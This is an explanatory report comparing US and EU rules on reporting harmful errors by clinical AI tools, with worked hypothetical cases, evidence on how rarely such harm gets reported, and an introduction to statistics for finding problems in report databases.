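Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider, normally the manufacturer, to collect and analyze data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its life. This overlaps heavily with the EU MDR, and a device maker may build the AI monitoring into its existing surveillance system. Article 72 usefully adds that, where relevant, the monitoring must cover how the system interacts with other AI systems. That could apply to a radiology department that runs several triage tools on one queue.

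Article 26 is a bigger change because it applies to deployers, here hospitals and clinics. They must monitor the system according to its instructions, pass relevant information to the provider, and keep any logs they control for at least six months. If a hospital has reason to think that using the system as instructed may pose a risk to health, it must inform the provider and the authority and suspend use. If it identifies a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately. This is close to a reporting duty, which the EU MDR does not impose on hospitals. But someone still has to recognize the incident, and if a harm is discovered a year later, the logs may have been deleted.

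Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days. The Act defines these to include death, serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Under Article 73(10), makers of medical devices need to report only the breaches of fundamental rights, because the EU MDR already deals with harm to health.

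A missed bleed would therefore have to be reported under the EU MDR but not under the AI Act. A tool that worked worse for one ethnic group might have to be reported under both, if the difference injured someone and also amounted to unlawful discrimination. The Alzheimer's tool that Rotalinti and colleagues imagine, which wrongly flags people with unfamiliar accents, might qualify. Discrimination of this kind is hard to report because it shows up in comparisons between groups of patients and hardly ever in a single complaint. Article 73(10) limits only what must be reported to the authorities under Article 73, so it probably doesn't change the hospital's own duty under Article 26.

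None of these duties binds the makers or users of medical AI yet. The original Act applied them to AI in medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing this to August 2, 2028 at the latest, and the 2026 amendments appear to have adopted that date. Even then, the Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly. A hospital could keep using today's head-scan tool for years without Article 26 applying, although retraining the model might count as a significant change.

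### The proposal for a 30-day deadline

In December 2025 the European Commission (2025) proposed a wider reform of the device rules, partly to make the industry more competitive. The proposal would extend the general deadline for reporting serious incidents from 15 days to 30. The shorter deadlines for deaths, unanticipated deterioration and public health threats would not change.

The same proposal would amend Annex I of the AI Act, the list of product laws that determines how the Act applies to each industry. It would move medical devices to the part of the list where the Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply directly, and the Commission would instead have to write such requirements into the device rules. If that became law, Articles 26, 72 and 73 might never apply directly to medical AI. The duties this would remove for makers mostly repeat the EU MDR, but it would also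 remove hospitals' monitoring duties, the only set that the EU MDR does not contain.

The proposal is not yet law. The European Parliament's public health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, so the 30-day deadline has probably survived. The full Parliament was due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026). Parliament must then agree on a text with the Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the 15-day deadline stands until they do.

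One possible argument for lighter reporting is that incident reports can increase much faster than the safety actions they lead to. If, hypothetically, reports rose by 20% in a year while field safety corrective actions rose by only 1%, the extra reports would seem to have taken time and money and led to almost no additional corrective action.

Broad definitions and the instruction to report when in doubt could easily produce many reports of little value. For example, if makers' reports rose from 10,000 to 12,000 over a year and their corrective actions rose from 500 to 505, the share of reports matched by an action would fall from 5% to 4.2%.

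But the number of corrective actions is a poor measure of the value of reports, because one action can address many reports. Suppose a single fault causes all 100 of the fictional tool's harmful errors in a year. If hospitals reported 20 of them instead of 10, reports would double, but there would still be only one fault to fix. The average gap between reports would fall from 36 days to 18, so the maker might find the fault sooner, but a count of corrective actions would not show that benefit. The two percentages also would not show whether reports rose because more patients used the devices.

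A gap between reports and corrective actions also doesn't support a longer deadline, because a maker with 30 days must report the same incidents as a maker with 15. If there are too many reports, the remedy would be a narrower definition or wider use of the summaries that the regulation already allows. The better argument for 30 days is that a maker could finish more of its investigation and send one complete report instead of an incomplete one and a follow-up, which would save work for companies and authorities. That may be true, but the gap would not be evidence for it.

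At a steady rate of 100 harmful errors a year, about four more patients would be harmed in the extra 15 days. If a bad update suddenly raised the rate tenfold, about 41 more would be harmed, although the 2-day deadline ought to apply once the maker realized what was happening.

### The missed bleed under EU rules

In test event (a), the patient's permanent disability is a serious deterioration in health, and the delay in reading the scan makes an indirect causal link reasonably possible. However, it is uncertain whether the event was an "incident".

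Under the EU MDR, an event must qualify as an incident before it can be a serious incident. The US rules have no such step when the injury is serious. The manufacturer could argue, as in the United States, that a single miss within the device's stated sensitivity is not a malfunction, and also that it is not a deterioration in performance. It might also argue that such misses belong in trend reports with the expected side-effects, because it had documented and quantified them in advance.

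The second argument looks weak because a missed bleed is a failure of the tool's main function, which is not what "side-effect" usually means. The EU MDR also lacks the explicit exception for "expected erroneous results" found in the EU's regulation for laboratory tests. The first argument is harder to dismiss, but a maker that is unsure has to report. The safest reading is that event (a) is reportable.

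The same ambiguity affects misses that did no harm. If each of the tool's 2,700 misses a year is an incident, many are also serious incidents because they "might have led" to serious harm, and the maker would have to report them one by one or agree with the authorities to report them in summaries. If a miss within the stated sensitivity is not an incident, the maker might report none of them.

The deadline is probably 15 days, because a missed bleed is the most predictable way for this tool to fail and the deterioration would therefore be hard to call unanticipated. Suppose, as in the US example, that the radiologist makes the connection on June 1, 2026 and the manufacturer hears of it on June 15.

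| Test event (a) | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Must the hospital report? | Yes, to the manufacturer within 10 work days | Not under the EU MDR; some national laws require it |
| Does it matter whether the tool malfunctioned? | No, because the injury is serious | Possibly |
| Manufacturer's deadline | July 15 | June 30, or June 25 if the harm was unanticipated |
| Deadline under the proposed reform | No change | July 15, or June 25 if the harm was unanticipated |
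| Who receives the manufacturer's report? | FDA | The authority of the country where it happened |
| Can the public read it? | Yes, with identifying details removed | Not in any EU-wide database |

If the radiologist never connects the case to the tool, the European hospital has nothing to report either. Under the EU rules, only the maker's surveillance duty might still reveal the case. If the maker's surveillance plan compared the tool's outputs with final radiology reports, the unflagged bleed would show up as a mismatch, and the maker could ask the hospital what happened to the patient. A plan that relied on complaints, literature searches and an annual customer survey would almost certainly miss it.

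## Which clinical AI tools fall outside these rules, and who collects their errors?

The FDA and EU reporting rules cover only medical devices. The head-scan tool is a device in both places because it analyzes a medical image. The scribe in test event (b) and the language-model assistant in (c) may not be devices. If they aren't, the device rules don't require their makers to tell anyone when they learn that a patient was harmed.

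### Where the United States draws the line

In December 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which removed five kinds of software function from the legal definition of a device. The five are administrative support for a health care facility, encouragement of a healthy lifestyle, electronic patient records, the transfer or display of test results and other device data, and some clinical decision support. The exclusions apply to individual functions, so a hospital's record system can contain both device and non-device functions.

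Most of the exclusions have conditions. The exclusion for patient records, which the FDA's *Report on Risks and Benefits to Health of Non-Device Software Functions* (2024) reprints, covers software that does the job of a paper chart. It applies only if health professionals or people they supervise created or reviewed the records, the software is part of a certified health record system, and the software does not interpret the records for diagnosis or treatment.

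Decision support has to meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's history or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional. Software that advises patients does not qualify.
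4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 29, 2026) explains how the agency interprets these conditions. A single blood glucose result is medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous monitor is a pattern, so software that analyzes the stream is a device. To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that makers describe in plain language how they developed and tested the software, and that the output flag missing or unexpected data. Software for urgent decisions cannot meet this condition because the clinician would have no time to check the output.

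Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software had to offer a list of options to fall outside device regulation. *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (Danzis and Dworkin, 2026) calls the new treatment of single recommendations the most consequential change. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements. One of the FDA's examples is a tool that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same tool predicted events in the next 24 hours, the FDA would regulate it as a device. The long-range version still seems to be a device in law, but its maker presumably faces little risk of enforcement if it never files a report.

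The fourth condition is a weak safeguard because it depends on what the maker intends clinicians to be able to do, which they may not actually do. In the same guidance, the FDA describes automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a computer's suggestion. A doctor who accepts a wrong answer without opening the references can harm a patient as badly as if there were none, yet those references help keep the tool outside the reporting rules.

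The health secretary can bring an excluded decision-support function back under regulation by finding that it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. But that finding needs evidence of harm, which nobody is required to report.

### Where the European Union draws it

Under the EU MDR, software is a device if its intended purpose is medical, such as diagnosis, prediction or treatment. The intended purpose is the use that the manufacturer describes in its labelling, instructions, advertising and clinical evaluation. General-purpose software is not a device merely because a hospital uses it, and software that only stores or transmits data normally isn't one either.

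Some ordinary tools could count as medical devices in the EU but not in the US. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the *Snitem* case, under the law that preceded the EU MDR, that software is a device if it checks a patient's data for contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses. The FDA lists notifications about drug interactions and allergies as examples of decision support that is not a device.

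Rule 11 of the EU MDR then sets the risk class of software that qualifies as a medical device. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa, but it moves up to IIb if the decisions it informs could cause serious deterioration or lead to surgery, and to III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Most other software is in class I. Makers of commercial devices in every class must report serious incidents.

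Article 5(5) exempts a health institution that makes a device and uses it only in-house from most of the regulation, including incident reporting. The device must still meet the basic safety and performance requirements, and the institution must work under a quality management system and document why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. It may not transfer the device to another legal entity or make it on an industrial scale. It must also review experience from clinical use and correct problems, but the article does not require it to tell anyone about an injury unless the national authority asks. Member states can impose further requirements.

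### Which side common tools are on

| Tool | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Scribe that only drafts notes | Probably not a device | Probably not a device |
| Scribe that also suggests diagnoses | Device, unless it meets the four conditions | Device |
| Sepsis alarm in a health record | Device | Device |
| Drug-allergy check | Not a device, if it meets the four conditions | Device |
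| Hospital-built sepsis alarm | Device, though the hospital's duties are unclear | Device, but exempt from most rules if Article 5(5) applies |
| General chatbot | Not a device, unless its maker intends a medical use | Not a device, unless its maker intends a medical use |

The FDA's guidance does not mention ambient scribes. A scribe that drafts a note for a doctor to approve resembles record-keeping, although a stand-alone product may not meet the requirement for a certified system. Its maker could also argue that dictation was never a device function. These arguments are weaker if the software also interprets the audio, because one of the FDA's examples of a device is software that diagnoses bronchitis from the sound of a cough.

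The FDA can regulate a prediction model as a medical device even when the model is part of a health record. Its examples of device functions include alarms for sepsis or stroke and software that uses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings to warn that a patient is getting worse.

American hospitals that build such models have no equivalent of Article 5(5). Part 803 exempts a licensed practitioner who makes a device solely for their own patients, but the exemption does not obviously cover a hospital's data science team. On a strict reading, a hospital that builds its own sepsis alarm is a manufacturer and has a manufacturer's duty to report. It is uncertain whether the FDA would enforce that duty against a hospital.

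Whether a chatbot counts as a medical device depends largely on what the company says about it. The FDA can infer a medical purpose from advertising or promotional claims, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims (2026). A chatbot sold to patients as a source of diagnoses is a device, but a general assistant whose seller disclaims medical use probably isn't, even if thousands of doctors ask it about doses.

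Companies also decide for themselves, at least at first, whether their software is a device. Bass, Berry & Sims describe makers of nearly identical remote-monitoring software who reach opposite conclusions, and products that become devices as their makers add features. This distorts the public record, because if two companies sell the same faulty software and only one treats it as a device, only that company has to file reports, and its product will look like the dangerous one.

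### The missing allergy and the tenfold dose

In event (b), a scribe left a penicillin allergy out of a clinic note, and a patient had a severe reaction. If the scribe only drafts notes, probably nobody in the United States has to file a device report. Even if it were a device, a physician's office would be exempt, so only the maker would have to report, and only if it heard about the case.

The reaction might still reach the FDA as a drug report, because doctors can report reactions voluntarily and drug companies must pass on those they learn about. But severe reactions to penicillin in allergic patients are well known, and the report would probably mention the penicillin and not the scribe.

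Whether the EU MDR requires a report depends on whether the scribe has a medical purpose. Its maker would say that it only records. A national authority could reply that software that selects what to leave out of a note does more than store data. If the authority prevailed, the omission would very likely be a serious incident, and the maker would have to report it. Otherwise, no report would be required.

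In event (c), a pharmacist caught a dose ten times too high. Suppose first that the assistant is a product for clinicians. FDA guidance lists a tool that recommends a drug in line with its approved labelling as an example of software that is excluded from the device rules. The assistant's answer contradicted the labelling, but the exclusion depends on what the maker intended, so one wrong answer probably does not make the assistant a device. If it is a device for another reason, such as hiding its sources, the maker must report any error that counts as a reportable malfunction. A tenfold overdose of many drugs would be dangerous enough to qualify. The hospital has no duty to report because nobody was hurt.

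In the EU, an assistant sold for dosing advice is a medical device, so its maker would probably have to report the near miss. If the pharmacist's colleague had asked a general chatbot instead, nobody in either place would have to report the answer.

### Who collects these errors instead

The FDA receives very few reports of these errors. Its report on non-device software describes three adverse event reports about excluded decision support for the two years to July 2024. In one, a tool failed to warn of some drug allergies because it matched allergy codes incorrectly. The other two concerned software that checks medication orders. None of the three described harm to a patient.

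The FDA concluded that the five kinds of excluded software had more benefits than risks, but acknowledged that adverse events may be underrepresented because nobody has to report them. Three reports nationwide in two years give almost no indication of how often such software fails. In July 2026, the agency asked for more evidence for its next report, with a deadline of August 13.

The most direct alternative is the Problem Reporting Network run by ECRI, a patient-safety nonprofit. The network has taken reports of device problems since 1972, and in August 2026 ECRI explicitly extended it to clinical AI. Clinicians and hospitals can report errors, malfunctions and near misses whether or not the software counts as a device, so the network would accept both (b) and (c). ECRI's staff investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they believe there is a hazard, they notify the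 manufacturer and encourage a correction, and they may publish an alert. The manufacturer doesn't have to do anything in response.

The network is free and confidential, and it covers AI scribes, the AI tools that respondents to an ECRI survey encountered most often. But an error gets reported only if someone suspects the software. The network also doesn't record how often each tool is used, so ECRI could learn that a scribe omits allergies but not whether it does so once in a thousand notes or once in a million. ECRI's separate work with the FDA concerns AI medical devices, so it doesn't cover non-device tools.

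Patient safety organizations offer stronger confidentiality. Under a 2005 federal law, a hospital can send them accounts and analyses of errors that, with limited exceptions, nobody can obtain for a lawsuit. The protection does not cover the patient's original medical record or excuse a hospital from filing reports that Part 803 requires. ECRI and the Institute for Safe Medication Practices jointly run one of these organizations, which has gathered more than 8 million reports of safety events of all kinds.

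Legal protection probably makes staff more candid, but it also keeps the details from people who could use them. A patient safety organization can analyze reports from many hospitals and advise its members, but it has no general duty to tell the software's maker, the FDA or the public. The law lets a hospital give the FDA protected material about products it regulates, but that permission may not cover an AI scribe that isn't a medical device.

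The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published joint guidance in September 2025. They recommend that hospitals monitor the AI tools they use and voluntarily report safety events, with identifying details removed, to bodies such as patient safety organizations. The guidance also covers tools that are not medical devices, but it creates no new database, so who sees a report depends on where the hospital sends it. Hospitals can ignore the guidance without losing their accreditation.

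### Should hospital-built models have their own rules?

Scott Gottlieb, who led the FDA from 2017 to 2019, wants Congress to create a separate regulatory framework for clinical AI models that academic medical centers develop and use themselves. In a 2026 opinion piece in *JAMA Health Forum*, he argued against both regulating them as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. Three experts who spoke to RAPS supported the plan.

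There is a good case for treating hospital-built models differently from commercial ones. A hospital that builds its own model has both the outputs and the patients' later records, so it can compare them without asking anyone for data, which commercial makers often can't do. Requiring a full FDA application for every local model might also lead hospitals to stop building them, or to build them without disclosing them.

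Rare errors are hard to detect in a tool that a hospital builds for its own use. If the tool made harmful errors as rarely as the fictional head-scan tool, the hospital might need six years of use to see even one, and it would probably have retrained the model by then. No other hospital uses the tool, so there are no reports elsewhere to combine with its own. Hospitals that built similar models with similar faults could still learn from one another, but only if they reported those faults to the same place. Lighter rules that dropped the duty to report would remove that chance, as Article 5(5) largely does in Europe.

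A new category would also give developers another boundary to dispute, for example when a medical center shares its model with an affiliated hospital or sells it to a start-up. Congress could limit the damage by easing review before use while still requiring reports of harmful errors and counts of uses.

The existing gaps are harder to close because nobody wants the duty to report errors. In October 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged the FDA not to treat software as a device if it falls outside the statutory definition (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). The same month, provider groups asked the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety of generative AI devices (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Both positions are defensible, because the Chamber is right that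 the FDA can't rewrite the statute, and makers know their software best. But if the FDA accepted both, there would still be no one responsible for reporting what the scribe in event (b) left out.

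## How many harmful events are ever reported?

For drugs, the usual estimate is that clinicians report about 6% of harmful reactions. It comes from Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), a review of 37 studies from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of the reactions that researchers found had never reached a reporting scheme. The middle half of the studies imply reporting rates from 2% to 18%.

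No one seems to have estimated how many harmful events involving clinical AI are reported, so the figure for drugs is a starting point. How far it applies depends on how researchers arrived at it and on whether people notice AI errors as readily as drug reactions.

### Counting events that nobody reported

To estimate a reporting rate, researchers have to count the harm again by a more thorough method, such as reviewing every chart on a ward or following up each patient who takes a certain drug. They then check how many of the events they found are also in the reporting scheme. If they found 200 drug reactions and 12 of those are in the scheme, the reporting rate is 6%.

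The result is only as accurate as the second count. If the search misses reactions, the reporting rate will usually look too high, because probably nobody reported those reactions either. The rate will look too low if the search picks up every mild rash, since few people would expect a doctor to report them all.

The reporting rates for serious reactions therefore matter more, but they are also low. In general practice, Hazell and Shakir found a median reporting rate of 5% for all reactions and 20% for serious ones. In hospital studies, the rate for serious reactions was only 5%. In 19 studies of a particular serious reaction to a particular drug, the median was 15%.

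Individual results differ even more. Canada's national program received reports of only 4% of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*. The same review cites a study at one Australian center where staff had reported 71.6% of 81 severe skin reactions. Such reactions are hard to overlook, so much of the gap probably comes from local reporting habits. A national average of 6% could therefore include some hospitals that report most serious harm and many that report almost none.

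Researchers can also estimate a reporting rate without matching individual events. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) compared the number of reports per 10,000 daily doses sold with the number of reactions per 10,000 daily doses used in an active surveillance study. This method would suit AI, because makers can count scans more easily than drug companies can count doses taken. But it needs enough events. At 1 harmful error in 10,000 scans, researchers would have to follow up 300,000 patients, more than three months of the fictional tool's national use, to find about 30 errors.

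### Why clinicians do not report

In 1976 W. H. W. Inman, who worked on drug safety in Britain, drew up a list of reasons for not reporting that became known as the "seven deadly sins". Later researchers have added to it. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, sorted the findings of 65 studies under these headings:

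| Reason | What it means | Share of studies that found it | Average share of respondents who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Not recognizing a reaction, or not knowing what to report or how | 86% | 38% |
| Lethargy | No time or interest, or forgetting | 85% | 33% |
| Complacency | Believing that drugs on sale are safe and their serious reactions already known | 46% | 29% |
| Diffidence | Fear of looking foolish for reporting a mere suspicion | 45% | 27% |
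| Insecurity | Believing it is nearly impossible to tell whether the drug was the cause | 34% | 34% |
| Legal worries | Fear of involvement in a lawsuit | 29% | 20% |
| Indifference | Believing that one case adds nothing | 28% | 24% |

One percentage column shows how many of the studies mentioned a reason, and the other shows the average share of people in those studies who gave it. Ignorance, for example, came up in 86% of the studies, but on average 38% of the people in them gave it as a reason. Age, sex and other personal characteristics made little difference, and attitudes had changed little since the same group's previous review in 2009.

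Surveys like these miss any reactions that respondents failed to recognize, and there could be many. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland*, 55 of 132 health professionals had never reported a reaction, and 43 of those 55 said they would have reported one if they had noticed it. Some of the 43 may never have seen a reaction, but others must have mistaken patients' reactions for something else, which a survey of their attitudes would not reveal.

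### Training helps for a while

If people fail to report because they don't know what to report or don't get round to it, training ought to help. Several researchers have tested this in trials. Figueiras, Herdeiro and colleagues (2006), in *An educational intervention to improve physician reporting of adverse drug reactions*, studied all National Health System physicians in the north of Portugal. They randomized doctors in geographical clusters to make it less likely that trained doctors would pass the lesson on to colleagues in the control group. The educational visits took place between March and July 2004, and follow-up lasted 13 to 16 months. A 2007 trial in the same region, *Strategies to increase the sensitivity of pharmacovigilance in Portugal*, assigned 103 pharmacists to workshops and 261 to telephone interviews, with 1,103 as controls.

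Training increases reporting. *Educational interventions in pharmacovigilance*, a meta-analysis, pooled five randomized trials and found that training multiplied the odds of reporting by 4.7 (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 9.1). Workshops multiplied the odds by 6.3 and telephone training by 2.6, though the confidence interval for telephone training included no effect. Results varied considerably across the five trials, so the pooled figure is a rough guide to what any one hospital could expect.

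If 6% of reactions are normally reported, making the odds of reporting 4.7 times as high would raise that share to about 23%, which would still leave more than three-quarters unreported. Even this estimate is generous, because the trials measured how much clinicians reported, not what share of all reactions they reported.

The gains also fade. In *Increasing adverse drug reaction reporting*, a trial at three medical centers, one center received posters, lectures, online courses and reminders. The odds of reporting there rose to 74 times those at the two control centers, then gradually fell. Because only one center received the intervention, much of the 74-fold difference may be due to other features of that center. García-Abeijon and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the Portuguese trial of visits, found the same decline after other educational sessions and recommend repeating them periodically.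 They also found evidence that payment and easier electronic forms increase reporting.

### What hospitals' own systems miss

Hospital staff fail to report most harm even to their own hospital, though some of the reluctance to file drug reports might be because those go to an outside body. The best evidence is *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), from the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG). Reviewers screened the records of 780 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008, partly with a trigger tool, a checklist of clues that something went wrong. Physicians then read the suspicious cases and found 302 events in which care had harmed a patient.

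The inspector general's office asked the hospitals whether their incident systems had a record of each event. The hospitals answered for 293 events, of which staff had reported 40, or 14%. Staff had reported only 2 of the 18 events that ended in death or permanent disability. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because about two years had passed since the events when the hospitals searched for reports.

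Reporting depended heavily on the type of event. Staff had reported every patient fall in the sample, but only 1 of 17 catheter-related harms. A fall is sudden and obviously an incident, while a catheter infection develops over days and is common enough to seem normal. Hospital administrators thought staff had not perceived 62% of all the events as reportable, most often because nobody had made a noticeable error or because the harm was an expected side effect. That 62% includes the 5% of events whose symptoms appeared only after the patient went home.

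Administrators said staff would normally have reported the other 25%. So even if staff had always followed their hospital's usual reporting practice, the systems would have captured only 38% of the harm. To capture the rest, staff would have had to change their minds about what counts as an incident.

The office later repeated the exercise for patients who left hospital in October 2018. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* reports that hospitals still missed about half of harm events. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals had captured 94 of 266 events (35%) and missed 49%, and it was unclear whether they had captured the other 16%. They were no more likely to have captured severe events than temporary ones.

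The earlier figure of 14% and the later one of at least 35% aren't comparable, because the later study also counted events captured by surveillance systems that do not rely on staff reports. Hospitals had flagged 54% of the captured events through a review of medical records. The later study is therefore better evidence that searching for harmful events works than that staff have become more willing to report them.

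Hospitals often fail to report harmful events even when the law requires it. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) found that Medicare or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events to an outside body, and that hospitals had reported 5 of those 15. One of the other 10 was a death that the reviewers attributed to a five-day delay before surgery, and the hospital could not confirm whether it had told the state. With only 15 events, the true share reported could be from about 12% to 62%, and the office counted "don't know" as not reported. None of the events fell under the FDA's separate rule for device injuries, so the study did not test compliance with that rule, but hospitals probably don't follow it much more faithfully than the others.

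### Late reports on devices

Researchers have paid much less attention to unreported device harm than to unreported drug reactions. The largest recent study, *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025), is about late reports. For 4.4 million reports that manufacturers sent to the FDA between September 2019 and December 2022, it compared the date the manufacturer said it had learned of the event with the date the FDA received the report.

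The "nearly 30%" of reports that were late or lacked valid dates combines two problems. About 13.5% of reports arrived after the 30-day deadline, two-thirds of them more than six months after the manufacturer had learned of the event. Another 15.5% had missing or invalid dates, so nobody can tell whether they were late. The journal's press release, BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, includes both groups in its headline figure of over 1.2 million late reports. About 600,000 reports were demonstrably late, including 1,004 reports of deaths.

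More than half of the late reports came from three manufacturers, so the average gives little idea of how a particular AI company would behave. The harm a delay could cause is easier to estimate. If the maker of the fictional head-scan tool held back a report for six months, and that report would have led it to the fault, about 50 more patients would be harmed in the meantime.

The study covers only events that manufacturers eventually reported. It cannot show how many other events they never heard about, or heard about but did not report, so it does not give a reporting rate for devices.

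### Would people report AI errors more or less often?

Drug reactions are easier to notice than AI errors because the drug itself affects the patient's body. If a patient develops a rash after starting a new tablet, the doctor can suspect the tablet. When software fails to flag a bleed, the patient gets worse in the same way as other patients with untreated bleeds, with no new kind of symptom to suggest a software error.

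In the 2025 inspector general's study, hospitals said that 20% of the patient harm events they missed were difficult to distinguish from the patient's underlying disease, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*. Harm from a late or wrong diagnosis almost always looks like the disease. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Medical Device (AIaMD) Adverse Event Reporting*, a plan for a review of AI device reports, Kale, Dattani and colleagues (2023) reasonably predicted that reporting would be particularly low for such indirect harms.

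Colleagues may also attribute an AI error to a clinician. The late reading in test event (a) and the penicillin prescription in (b) both have a human explanation that is true but incomplete, and an investigation might well stop there. The clinician who could point to the software then has the most to lose from drawing attention to the case.

The FDA learns of a harmful AI error only if someone notices that the patient was harmed and suspects the software, the hospital tells the maker, and the maker judges the event reportable. If each of these four steps happened half the time, about 6% of harmful errors would be reported (½ × ½ × ½ × ½). The one-half figure is hypothetical, but the example shows that reporting rates can be very low without anyone being especially negligent.

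Reporting may be better for some AI tools. A radiologist who opens an unflagged scan and sees a bleed knows at once that the tool missed it, and the software's log can confirm the miss later. Clinicians may also be more willing to report an error if they would otherwise take the blame for it alone. These advantages are greatest for image-reading tools and much smaller for scribes and risk scores.

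An ECRI survey published in August 2026 suggests that even the people responsible for safety often don't know whether they have encountered an AI error. Of 124 respondents, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance, 31% had encountered an AI output in the past year that they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, reported an error that had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

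The survey can't show how often AI tools go wrong, because nobody counted how many outputs the respondents' organizations had received. One bad note in ten thousand and one in ten would both count as a "yes". The 9% doesn't measure harm either, since an error can reach a patient without harming them. Respondents judged for themselves what was incorrect, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer. Even if the sample had been random, 11 people out of 124 would be compatible with a true figure of about 5% to 15%.

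The most useful result is probably that 35% did not know whether they had met a wrong output, since a person who does not know this can't report one. Some of the 34% who answered "no" may also have met one without noticing. The 35% figure does not mean that a third of the respondents overlooked an error.

### The head-scan tool at a 6% reporting rate

The fictional tool makes 100 harmful errors a year in 1,000,000 scans. At a reporting rate of 6%, hospitals across the country would report 6 of those errors a year, or one every two months. A single hospital, with one harmful error every two years, would send a report about once every 33 years. Nearly all of the 200 hospitals would send nothing in a given year.

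Six reports out of 100 cases could still be enough to find the fault. If three of them described small bleeds near the base of the skull, the maker would know where to look. The hospital administrators in the inspector general's 2012 report knew that incident reports gave an incomplete count, but they valued them because staff could describe what had happened in more detail than any other source.

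Six reports a year are much less useful for judging whether the tool is getting worse, because chance alone would move the number between about 2 and 11. If harmful errors rose by half, from 100 to 150, the expected number of reports would rise only to 9, still well within that range. A successful training program could raise reports to 23 even if errors did not increase.

Nobody can estimate the number of harmful errors from the number of reports without knowing what share of those errors is reported. Six reports a year would imply about 33 harmful errors if 18% were reported, and 300 if 2% were.

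## What can statistics find in a database of reports?

A count of reports in MAUDE gives no error rate, because MAUDE does not record how many scans a tool has read and nobody knows what share of errors people report. Suppose MAUDE holds twelve reports on each of two tools, one that has read 2,000,000 scans and one that has read 20,000. If hospitals report the same share of errors for both, the less-used tool makes a hundred times as many errors per scan.

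The share of reports that describe a harm doesn't measure how often the harm occurs. In *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters*, Segar, Lambeth and colleagues (2026) sorted 6,930 MAUDE reports on catheters that treat an irregular heartbeat with electrical pulses. Farapulse had the most reports of any model, and 15.6% of its reports mentioned fluid around the heart or tamponade, in which the fluid compresses the heart. In a registry of 17,642 Farapulse procedures, tamponade occurred in 0.36%. The percentages differ so much mainly because people don't file reports about procedures that go well.

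Since the late 1990s, organizations that monitor drug safety have partly worked around the lack of usage data with disproportionality analysis. Analysts compare the share of a product's reports that describe one kind of event with the same share for other products, to see whether it is unusually large. Because both figures are shares of reports, analysts don't need to know how often people used the products.

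### Comparing shares of reports

Suppose the fictional head-scan tool collects 60 reports in two years. Twelve describe harmful errors, as expected at a 6% reporting rate, and all twelve are coded "missed finding". The other 48 concern crashes, slow image transfers and similar problems. All the other devices in the database together have 10,000 reports, 200 of them coded "missed finding".

| | "Missed finding" | Other events | Total |
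|---|---|---|---|
| Head-scan tool | a = 12 | b = 48 | 60 |
| All other devices | c = 200 | d = 9,800 | 10,000 |
| Total | 212 | 9,848 | 10,060 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides one share by the other:

PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)] = (12 ÷ 60) ÷ (200 ÷ 10,000) = 0.20 ÷ 0.02 = 10

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of shares:

ROR = (a ÷ b) ÷ (c ÷ d) = (12 ÷ 48) ÷ (200 ÷ 9,800) = 12.25

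The two figures are nearly equal when the event makes up a small share of every product's reports, but they differ here because it makes up a fifth of the head-scan tool's reports. Chance is a poor explanation for either figure, since the 95% confidence interval for the PRR runs from about 6 to 17.

The PRR compares the share of a tool's reports that describe missed findings with the same share for other devices, so a PRR of 10 does not mean that the tool misses ten times as many findings. If the maker fixed a bug that had caused 36 of the tool's 48 reports of other problems, the PRR would rise to 25, even if the tool missed no more bleeds than before. If a tool crashed, raised false alarms and missed findings ten times as often as other devices, its PRR for missed findings would be 1, because its mix of reports would be the same as theirs.

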